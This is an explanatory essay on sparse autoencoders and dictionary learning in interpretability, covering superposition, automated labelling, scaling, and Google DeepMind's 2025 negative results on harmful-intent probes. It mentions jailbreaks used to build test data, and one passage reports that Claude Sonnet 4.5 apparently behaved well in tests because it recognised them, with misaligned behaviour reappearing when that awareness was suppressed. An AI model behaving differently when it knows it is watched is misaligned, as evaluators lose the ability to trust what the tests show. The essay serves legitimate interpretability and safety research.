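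The early work had few follow-ups. The main papers appeared about once every year or two, mostly from different groups. Elhage and colleagues mention that Goh extended Arora's idea to other kinds of embedding, and Bricken and colleagues mention a version that used a topic model. Yun's is the only pre-2022 work on their list that applied a dictionary to a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and the GPT models.

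The claim that AI safety researchers made no use of the early work holds up best. The predecessors that Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. name for dictionary learning on language are either natural language processing papers or work that followed *Toy Models*. People did return to the early work after *Toy Models*. The blogger credwood called Yun's paper the most promising work in the area in an informal note, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, and adapted its code to GPT-style models. At the time, Anthropic had published results only on toy models.

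### Why few people used it

Timing partly explains why the early work was little used. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a brief surge of interest in word vectors after word2vec appeared in 2013. By 2016, critics had noted that some interesting properties of embeddings did not correlate with how models behaved on tasks, and a 2017 analysis found that word frequency heavily influenced the vectors' geometry. SPINE came out only about a year before BERT, and transformers then took over. This explains why work on word embeddings lapsed, but not why so few people tried the method on BERT. Lack of computing power was not the obstacle, since Yun's dictionary took about two days to train on a single consumer graphics card.

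Researchers who wanted to look inside BERT already had probes, which they had been training since about 2016. They also had corpora labelled for parts of speech and syntax, and specific hypotheses from linguistics. Few of them were asking questions that a list of unlabelled atoms would help to answer. But without proper baselines, some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. This could have led researchers to look for an alternative, though much of the response was to design better probes.

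A lack of theory only partly explains why the early work was little used. Arora and colleagues had derived why a word's vector should be a sum of vectors for its senses. But their derivation gives no reason to expect a sparse sum in BERT, which can use the context to pick the sense.

Reading atoms by hand was also slow. Yun and colleagues, for example, had to sort sentence-level atoms from longer-range ones by eye. But this can't have been the main obstacle, because the revival began in 2022, before anyone had automated labelling.

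The remaining explanation is purpose. Dictionaries had brought small and mixed gains on ordinary tasks, so engineers had little reason to use them. A list of everything a network represents doesn't much help someone classify film reviews, but it could be very valuable to someone who needs to know whether the network represents something dangerous that nobody has thought to test for. *Toy Models* introduced this purpose together with a new theory, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more. Arora's theory had no comparable effect, which suggests that the purpose was more important. Interest in language models was also growing quickly after GPT-3, which would have helped almost any method.

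### Superposition and its sparsity condition

Elhage and colleagues asked when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew what the features were. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover it:

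h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss was the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers designated as important. With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, along directions no longer at right angles. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

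The smallest case, with two equally important features and only one dimension, shows why. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. One option is to store the first feature and always guess the average value, p/2, for the second. The expected squared error is then p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, h is positive, and the ReLU returns x₁ for the first feature and zero for the second. If only the second is active, the reverse happens. Errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The average squared error is then 1/3, so the expected error is p²/3.

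| Chance that a feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if the two share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 5%, it reduces the error by a factor of about 19. Elhage and colleagues compared arrangements like these and found that trained networks switch between them abruptly as sparsity changes.

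Only a limited number of features can share a space. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a few measurements. It implies that n features, each active with probability p, need a number of dimensions m at least proportional to −n p log p. For a fixed p, the maximum number of features therefore grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit is higher for rarer features. If each is active one time in 1,000 instead of one time in 100, about 6.7 times as many can fit. Many features of language are probably much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since a language model may hold information about some of them even though their names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

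The toy networks show that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues thought it likely that real networks use it too, but were much less sure that the detailed geometry would carry over. In 2025 Olah, Turner and Conerly studied a related effect, unwanted weights between features, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They had come to see these weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a whole model works, not just how it behaves on single examples.

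The safety argument was that someone who could list all of a network's features could make claims about all of them. A capable model has to represent deception to understand the world, so instead of looking for a "deception" feature and finding none, it would be more useful to show that no such feature takes part in certain computations. Showing this requires a complete list of features, which superposition makes hard to compile.

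Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get the list of features: train models that have no superposition, use a dictionary to find the features afterwards, or combine the two. Anthropic's team tried all three, and Bricken and colleagues explain with a small example why they gave up on the first. In the example, a neuron is either on or off, and one of four equally likely features occurs at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even when there is no superposition.

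### From toy data to a language model

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE on these activations with an L1 penalty.

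They had thought the SAE might find atoms that rebuilt the activations well but did not match the true features, and were slightly surprised when it recovered the features. They measured recovery by taking the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest atom, then averaging over the features. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries with one to eight times as many atoms as there were true features, provided the penalty was in the right range.

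A real language model has no known features to compare a dictionary against. The Conjecture team reasoned that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two that both succeed should agree. Arora and colleagues' restarts relied on the same idea. The team compared dictionaries trained on activations from a small six-layer transformer, taken from the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different atoms, and the team could not tell whether any of them had found the model's features.

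The report also estimated, very tentatively, that a model with 256-dimensional activations held more than 100,000 features. If that was right, finding the features of a large model might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because readers gave it too much weight, and he strongly suspected that the team had trained these SAEs too briefly. Looking back, he guessed that the report had sped up Anthropic's line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He had also supervised the project that became Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

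### Automated labelling

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. Their main comparison used dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions, which is 1,024 atoms for Pythia-70M. A training run took less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card. Reading a thousand atoms for each layer would have taken people much longer, so they used a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier in 2023 for labelling neurons:

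1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record the atom's coefficient at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest coefficients and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the atom responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten new fragments, five with high coefficients and five chosen at random, and have it predict the coefficient at each token.
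4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients, which is the atom's score.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each method. The atoms did better on average than the original coordinates, random directions and the directions from two older techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead was largest in the early layers. By layer 4 the atoms were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The researchers suggest that atoms in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which is not part of the labelling model's input.

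The first five atoms from one layer give an idea of typical quality:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The description of the highest-scoring atom covers two unrelated things. The score measures how well a description predicts the coefficients, so an atom with two meanings can score well if its description mentions both. Scores were much lower when all the test fragments were random, though the atoms still beat the alternatives.

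Automated labelling let researchers compare methods across hundreds of atoms, which in 2012–2021 had required paying human judges. The measure is noisy, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in an April 2024 progress update that it gives some useful signal but may introduce systematic biases. In one case it did better than the researchers, when the company's model Gemini found a meaning for an atom they had thought uninterpretable.

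### Changing the model's output

The early work also lacked evidence that the model used the atoms. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with the edit that replaces Bob with Vanessa. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed to edit fewer atoms than PCA directions to move the prediction a given distance. They did not compare the atoms with a direction fitted to the task itself, so the result favours dictionaries only over another unsupervised method.

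In a paper published a few weeks later, in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues went further with a much simpler model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the neurons' activations and looked closely at one with 4,096. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so its atoms could reflect patterns in the text that play no part in what the model does. To check this, they picked atoms with narrow meanings and tested when each was active, what happened when they removed it, and whether it appeared in a second model.

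One atom responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activate it, 81% are in Arabic script, rising to 98% when its coefficient is above 5 and falling to 25% when the coefficient is barely above zero. The atom also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which sometimes activates another atom instead. Setting the coefficient to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at its highest value pushed the model's output towards them. No single neuron is equivalent to the atom, and the closest one responds to a mixture of languages.

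This test, which Yun and colleagues had not run on atom 30, shows that the direction affects the output. It is less clear how far the result extends. Bricken and colleagues say they chose these atoms because they were easy to check. Their model also has only one layer, so an atom's effect on the output is nearly linear, which makes clean effects more likely.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random start. They matched each atom in the first model's dictionary with the atom in the second's that was active on the most similar set of tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons with neurons. Some of this gap is probably due to each atom having 4,096 candidate matches, while each neuron had 512. Still, the correlation between atoms was far above chance, and they took it as a sign that the atoms are not entirely specific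 to one model.

### What was new and what was not

Most of the method in the 2023 papers came from the work on word embeddings, including the dictionary model, the non-negative coefficients and the practice of naming atoms from their strongest examples. SPINE had already used an autoencoder, and adding an atom to change a result goes back at least to Zhang's "king" and "queen" example.

The later work differed mainly in studying generative language models instead of word embeddings. An embedding provides only one vector to learn from per word in its vocabulary, whereas a language model produces a new activation for every token it reads. Researchers could also remove an atom from a language model's activations and test whether this changed what the model wrote, while removing one from a word vector changed only which words were its neighbours.

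Shu and colleagues warn that the weak connection to earlier research leads people to rediscover techniques and overlook known baselines. The L1 penalty is an example. SPINE tried and rejected it in 2017, and statisticians knew that it shrinks coefficients, but the SAEs of 2022 and 2023 still used it. When Sharkey later listed shrinkage among the unsolved problems with SAEs, another researcher replied that they had thought L1 penalties were exactly what sparse reconstruction needed.

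Choosing an autoencoder over older algorithms also looks less necessary now. Bricken and colleagues had found that standard dictionary learning overfitted, and they doubted that it could handle enough data. The Stanford AI Lab group has since rewritten K-SVD to run about 10,000 times faster, reducing the time to learn a language model dictionary from millions of activations from an estimated 30 days to 8 minutes. The resulting dictionaries were competitive with SAEs on all six measures of SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The group suggests that two different methods may do equally well because both are close to the limit of what the problem allows. If so, a better training algorithm alone would not make dictionaries much more useful.

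### The growth of 2024

After 2023 the dictionaries grew quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to train SAEs on their own commercial models, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Team | Published | Atoms per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Anthropic | October 2023 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | May 2024 | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
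| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 2024 | up to 16 million |
| Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind | August 2024 | about 16,000 to 1 million |

Gemma Scope had smaller dictionaries but many more of them, over 400, covering every layer of the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and some layers of the one with 27 billion. Outside researchers could not examine the internals of Claude or GPT-4, and few could afford to train SAEs on this scale, so Gemma Scope gave them SAEs to experiment on. Another group released a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1.

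The atoms in the large models could be quite abstract. Shu and colleagues describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man", and one in GPT-4 that responds to statements that people have flaws. These examples show that some atoms in a very large dictionary are easy to interpret, but not what share of them are, or whether the atoms help anyone do a task better.

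The dictionaries also appeared to leave a lot out. OpenAI's researchers found that replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions could reduce its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Researchers also disagreed about how much compute it takes to train the dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues estimated orders of magnitude less than training the original model, while Shu and colleagues say it takes more. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of layers and the size of the dictionaries, since Cunningham's estimate is for small dictionaries and small models.

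None of this slowed the work much in 2024. In the April update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Eleven months later, it announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority.

### What TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka training repair

Much of the basic science went into new designs. Three of these became common, and each fixes a different problem with the original SAE.

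TopK, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, keeps only the k largest responses, so it avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. It also lets a researcher set the number of active atoms directly, instead of trying different values of λ until the L1 penalty gives the desired number.

In the two-dimensional example, where the vector's inner products with the three atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, TopK with k = 1 returns the correct code, (0, 0, 2). It also picks the right atom if the vector is longer or shorter. Its weakness is that k is the same for every vector. With k = 2, TopK has to add the second atom, and the rebuilt vector is (1.2, 3.2). BatchTopK, a later version, reduces this problem by fixing only the average number of active atoms over a batch of vectors.

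JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, gives each atom its own learned threshold θ. A response above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a response below it becomes zero:

aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

where zⱼ is the encoder's response for atom j. Like the Gated SAE, JumpReLU can therefore keep out weak responses without lowering strong ones, but it does so with a single set of encoder weights. Unlike TopK, it can use many atoms for a complicated vector and few for a simple one. But it is still as sensitive to length as the encoder with a bias. With a threshold of 1.7, a vector three times the third atom again activates all three atoms.

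JumpReLU is harder to train because its training loss directly penalises the number of active atoms, the L0 count. A small change in a threshold usually leaves this count the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Its designers therefore used an approximate gradient, calculated as if the jump were a steep slope.

Matryoshka training addresses a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow. Suppose a model has one feature for punctuation and another for commas, at right angles to each other, and both have strength 1 whenever there is a comma. A single atom halfway between them describes a comma with an L1 penalty of about 1.4, compared with 2 for two separate atoms, as with the combined atom in the two-dimensional example. Training therefore favours a comma atom that has absorbed the punctuation feature. The punctuation atom then stays off for commas, so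 anyone who uses it to detect punctuation will miss them.

Matryoshka training orders the atoms and makes the first ones reconstruct the input without the rest. For example, it might add up the reconstruction errors from using the first 1,000 atoms, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. If the first 1,000 include an atom for punctuation but none for commas, the punctuation atom has to be active on commas to keep the first error low. The early atoms therefore tend to stay general, and the later ones add detail. Reconstruction is usually somewhat less accurate for the same number of active atoms. The technique doesn't require an autoencoder, and the Stanford group has also built a Matryoshka version of its faster K-SVD.

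## What Google DeepMind tested in 2025 and what it concluded

The new designs of 2024 rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of atoms, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what researchers could do with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested SAEs on a problem that matters outside interpretability, detecting whether a chatbot's user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. A downstream task is one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability.

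### The task

The harmful prompts for training came from HarmBench, a public set of requests for testing chatbots' safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. To make the two classes harder to tell apart, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is extra text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most of the jailbreaks were role-playing scenarios, and one was a string of characters optimised by an algorithm. The labels reflected the user's intent, so a prompt was still labelled "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text.

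The out-of-distribution test changed several things at once. Its prompts came from different datasets, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. It also used new jailbreaks and new innocent requests about harmful texts.

| Set | Prompts | Jailbreaks | Innocent requests about a harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,046 | four | count its words; ignore it |
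| Validation | 1,014 | the same four | the same two |
| OOD | 3,850 | two others | repeat it in capitals; list synonyms |

When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training set, which made the out-of-distribution test harder. It left out jailbreaks with many tokens because they slowed the experiments.

Smith and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where probes worked most reliably. The model computes one activation per token at that layer, so the probe's scores for individual tokens have to be reduced to a single score for the prompt. Taking the highest score worked best, but using only the score at the marker that ends the user's message worked about as well. They think the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker.

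The team compared probes that used a few SAE atoms with a dense probe, which is a linear probe with a weight for every coordinate of the activation. The simplest SAE probe used one atom's coefficient as its score. The others were classifiers fitted to the coefficients of k atoms, with k between 2 and 50. The team chose these atoms either by taking those whose average coefficient differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts, or by fitting a regression with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave about k atoms, then refitting it on those atoms without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

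The team expected the dense probe to do at least as well as the SAE probes on familiar data, since it could use any direction. On unfamiliar data, the team thought the SAE probes might do better. A dense probe can use its thousands of weights to fit accidental differences between the training classes, which should be harder for a probe limited to a few meaningful atoms.

### The results

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000.

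Probes using a single atom did worse than this even on the training set. Probes using several atoms were nearly perfect on the training and validation sets but clearly worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about how many atoms close the gap to the dense probe on familiar data. In their summary, they write that it takes about 20 to fit the training set, but in their results section they write that five or more largely close the gap. They also call single atoms "much worse" in the summary, although in the results the best one from an improved SAE sometimes comes close to the dense probe.

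The team tried to make the comparison fairer by improving the SAEs. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary web-style text formatted as user prompts, never on the model's own replies, so they might have lacked atoms for things that matter mainly in conversation. The team therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and also fine-tuned the existing ones by training them further on that data. Both methods helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

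None of the refinements the team then tried made a clear difference. These included resetting some of the atoms before fine-tuning, so they could learn something new, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's data. Smith and colleagues suspect that their measurements may have been too noisy to show small gains. Still, if a modest amount of better data can halve the gap, some of the gap came from how the team trained these particular SAEs.

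A further test asked whether the SAEs had lost information about harmful intent. The team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, x̂, and compared it with the probe on the originals. If the probe's direction is w, its score on a rebuilt activation is

w·x̂ = a₁(w·d₁) + … + aₘ(w·dₘ) + w·b_dec

so it can draw on every active atom at once and does not have to choose a few. Any loss therefore comes from what the SAE failed to rebuild, and not from a limit on the number of atoms in the probe.

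| Loss from using rebuilt activations | Training | Test, familiar data | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the dense probe's scores, the original SAE raises the share of wrongly ordered OOD pairs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, and fine-tuning lowers it only to about 1 in 25. On familiar data the loss is tiny, so testing only on that data would have missed the problem. The difference suggests that the rebuilt activations keep enough information to separate the training classes but lose some of the information that generalizes to new data.

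The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have tied with it but had almost no room to beat it. To allow for this, the team had decided in advance that a near tie would also be encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a different way. The 0.999 may also overstate how well the dense probe detects intent. Most of the jailbreaks were variations on role-play, and the description suggests that only harmful prompts contained them. If so, a probe could score well partly by recognising their style. Both methods could use this cue, however, so it doesn't explain why the SAE probes lost.

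### From one result to a change of direction

The team's case for giving SAEs lower priority has four premises:

1. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers must judge SAEs by what they can do with them.
2. If SAEs are going to be very useful eventually, they should make something new possible today.
3. Detecting a property in unfamiliar data is a task on which SAEs should have an edge.
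4. SAEs lost on this task, and parallel studies of probing, steering and unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model) also found negative results.

Researchers had been troubled by the lack of a list of true features since the Conjecture report of 2022, and by 2025 the team doubted that such a list existed. Smith and colleagues accept that SAE atoms have far more structure than chance would produce. But the atoms that activate on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE atoms, often have no clear explanation. Weak coefficients are especially hard to interpret, and a specific atom can absorb a general one, as in the example of commas and punctuation. The team had therefore largely given up on using SAEs to find the model's true concepts before it wrote up the harmful-intent experiment. The experiment tested the more modest hope that an imperfect dictionary could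 still be useful.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected to using human labels as the test. If an atom matches a concept the model really uses, and that concept agrees with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent 98% of the time, the atom would describe the model correctly but still score lower than a probe fitted to the labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the SAE is working as intended. They argued that, whatever the reason, the result is evidence against SAEs as a tool for what they want to do. This is a good answer about usefulness, but it leaves open whether the atoms match what the model uses.

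Another objection to demanding results today is that important science often has no foreseeable use. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection when the Google DeepMind team defended its new approach in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had already granted that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it thought that too many already did, and that people more often persist too long with unproductive ideas than give up too soon.

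The objection is strongest against a method that is useful only when nearly complete. The safety argument in *Toy Models* needed a full list of features, and half a list would not support half of the conclusion. Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the post with the team, said many people had valued SAEs as a step towards such a list. He thought they should now lower their expectations, because SAEs had fallen well short of it. His own view was close to the team's, that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

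### Should a perfect SAE have won?

Marks's main disagreement was with the claim that OOD detection suits SAEs. He thought that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable atoms, with nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is.

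Smith and colleagues had already conceded much of this in the post. They wrote that they were now "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They divide what a probe can learn into three kinds of pattern. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but fails elsewhere, and the true signal holds in both. Since both kinds of probe were almost perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, noise was not the problem. The dense probe was simply better at picking the true signal over spurious correlations. The team offers four possible reasons:

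| Possible reason | What it would mean for SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | A basic limit of the method, or only a vague label |
| It is a simple combination, but the SAE has not learned those concepts cleanly | Better training could help |
| Directions that carry part of the signal are missing from the dictionary | Better training could help |
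| Spurious patterns have atoms of their own, so a sparse probe has no reason to avoid them | Removing those atoms by hand could help |

The team guessed that a mixture of these was responsible. It was wary of blaming a vague label, because the linear probe generalised well with the same labels. The team had in effect already removed atoms by hand, since SAE atoms had exposed a flaw in an early version of the data, which the team corrected before the final comparison. That correction also helped the dense probe, so the published result somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

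The test on rebuilt activations helps somewhat in choosing among the four explanations. That probe could use every atom, and it was unaffected by how neatly the atoms divided up the concepts. Its OOD loss is therefore best explained by missing directions, which are a fault of the SAE itself. Marks's objection does not apply to this evidence, because it concerns a perfect SAE and the one in the experiment had lost relevant information.

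Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Marks that he would have been happy with SAE probes slightly worse than dense ones. He took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the atoms and decides which ones a classifier may use. That would measure the benefit of understanding the atoms, whereas the atoms in the team's sparse probes were selected automatically.

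The premise that SAEs should have an advantage here is the weakest of the four. Without it, the result still shows that these SAEs lost information and that a method needing less compute worked better, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a good dictionary is possible.

### How much the other failures added

Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and Nanda gave Marks the same account. The team changed direction because of several failures on practical tasks, a growing list of flaws in the atoms, and the small number of successes. Those successes mostly involved simple concepts or somewhat contrived settings, though the team saw promise in auditing models and in suggesting hypotheses about datasets. It argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a great step forward.

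The strength of this argument depends on how hard people had looked, and where. Gemma Scope had been available to outside researchers for only about seven months. Marks also complained that interpretability researchers had chosen tasks poorly, often picking ones where their methods had no realistic advantage. Nanda agreed that the choices could have been much better and asked for suggestions.

Marks also thought that the result should lower expectations of the whole field of interpretability, not only of SAEs. Someone who uses a linear probe only as a classifier never interprets its direction, so a win for the probe suggests that the task did not need interpretability at all. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, largely agreed and said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He still thought that SAEs had produced too little for the effort the field had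 put into them.

### What the team concluded

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the moment but keep SAEs as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs and related techniques were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be". They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, since the large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. They also said explicitly that SAEs were not useless and that other people should not all stop working on them.

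The team also wanted researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It cited Matryoshka training as a good example of reducing a known flaw. It thought that training SAEs with less compute would also help, even with some loss of quality, and that other dictionary learning methods might too. The team could imagine returning to SAE research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. It set no numerical threshold for either condition, so there is no agreed way to tell when one has been met.

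When asked in late March whether his team had given up on SAEs, Nanda (2025) answered "Basically" (*White-box Methods for AI Control*). He said it was hopeless to try to decipher a model's true concepts perfectly, but that his team would still use an SAE when it was confused about a model's behaviour and needed new hypotheses. He doubted that any work then in progress would change his mind, though he said he would love it to.

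### Probes and pragmatism

In the experiment, linear probes worked better than the team expected. In September 2025 Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". Google has since deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, that existing probes generalise poorly from short inputs to long ones. The March experiment could not have revealed this because the team had left out the longest jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs, but found that broad generalisation also needed more varied training data. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the compute used. The near-perfect score on one OOD set therefore did not show that ordinary linear probes were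 ready for every kind of input, though these findings don't show that SAEs would have done better.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team drew on its experience to recommend a new general approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability. A researcher starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and develops a more complicated one only if they fail. Complete reverse-engineering of a network becomes one of several approaches that might work, and the team would judge it by its results on tasks as well.

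SAEs were the main cautionary example. The team said it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity, and had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but SAEs remained far from it, and the team could not tell what a smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, which suggested to the team that the reconstruction error contained real features.

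The team contrasted this with a case from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. A year earlier, the team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

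By then the team had a more specific view of where SAEs help. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda called them "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. He said SAEs lose to probes and simple steering directions when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team said it had lowered the priority of SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, "not because we thought the technique was useless". In a companion piece on research priorities, Google DeepMind listed SAEs among the tools for generating hypotheses. The priorities were broader and included explaining why a model misbehaved, monitoring with probes, and studying models that reason at length before they answer.

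### A second set of SAEs

Later the same month, the team released a much larger set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At some layers, the SAEs have up to about a million atoms. The release also includes transcoders, which use sparse atoms to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that researchers can trace a computation from layer to layer.

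The release applied several lessons from the March work. The team fine-tuned the chat models' SAEs on those models' own replies and used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. It also penalized atoms that are active too often, an idea Smith and colleagues had tested in the March post.

An L0 penalty, like the L1 penalty that Subramanian and colleagues criticised, limits how many atoms are active on average but does not stop a few from being active on most tokens. SAEs learned some atoms that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and readers often could not make sense of them. A penalty that rises with the square of an atom's frequency removed most of these atoms but made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues cautioned that the penalty might only split one obscure atom into several rarer ones.

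Releasing these SAEs was consistent with treating them as a tool. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to a surge of work using SAEs to study models' behaviour, and were less excited about research into new SAE designs. They note that researchers still do not agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and they list as an open problem whether downstream tasks can be found for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

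The team has shown little sign of returning to fundamental SAE research. Its list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, gained five entries around the middle of 2026, none with SAEs in the title. The titles concern models that behave differently when they know they are being tested, agents that compare one model with another, and the effects of fine-tuning data on safety.

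## Detecting and steering concepts chosen in advance

Researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on many concepts, including harmful intent. They choose a concept first, then try to detect it in a model's activations or change how much of it appears in the output. The simpler methods have usually done better. This is stronger evidence against dictionaries if the atoms were poor than if researchers picked the wrong ones.

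### What labels give a probe

Someone with plenty of labelled examples can fit a direction to the concept itself. An SAE's atoms are fixed and were learned to reconstruct activations in general, so even the closest atom will usually point somewhat away from the best direction. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 units along one direction, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Scoring activations along the concept's direction gives an AUROC of 0.98. An atom at 60 degrees to it picks up only half of the shift, and its AUROC is 0.86. A classifier can recover some of the difference by combining several atoms, but the SAE's code has still lost part of the activation.

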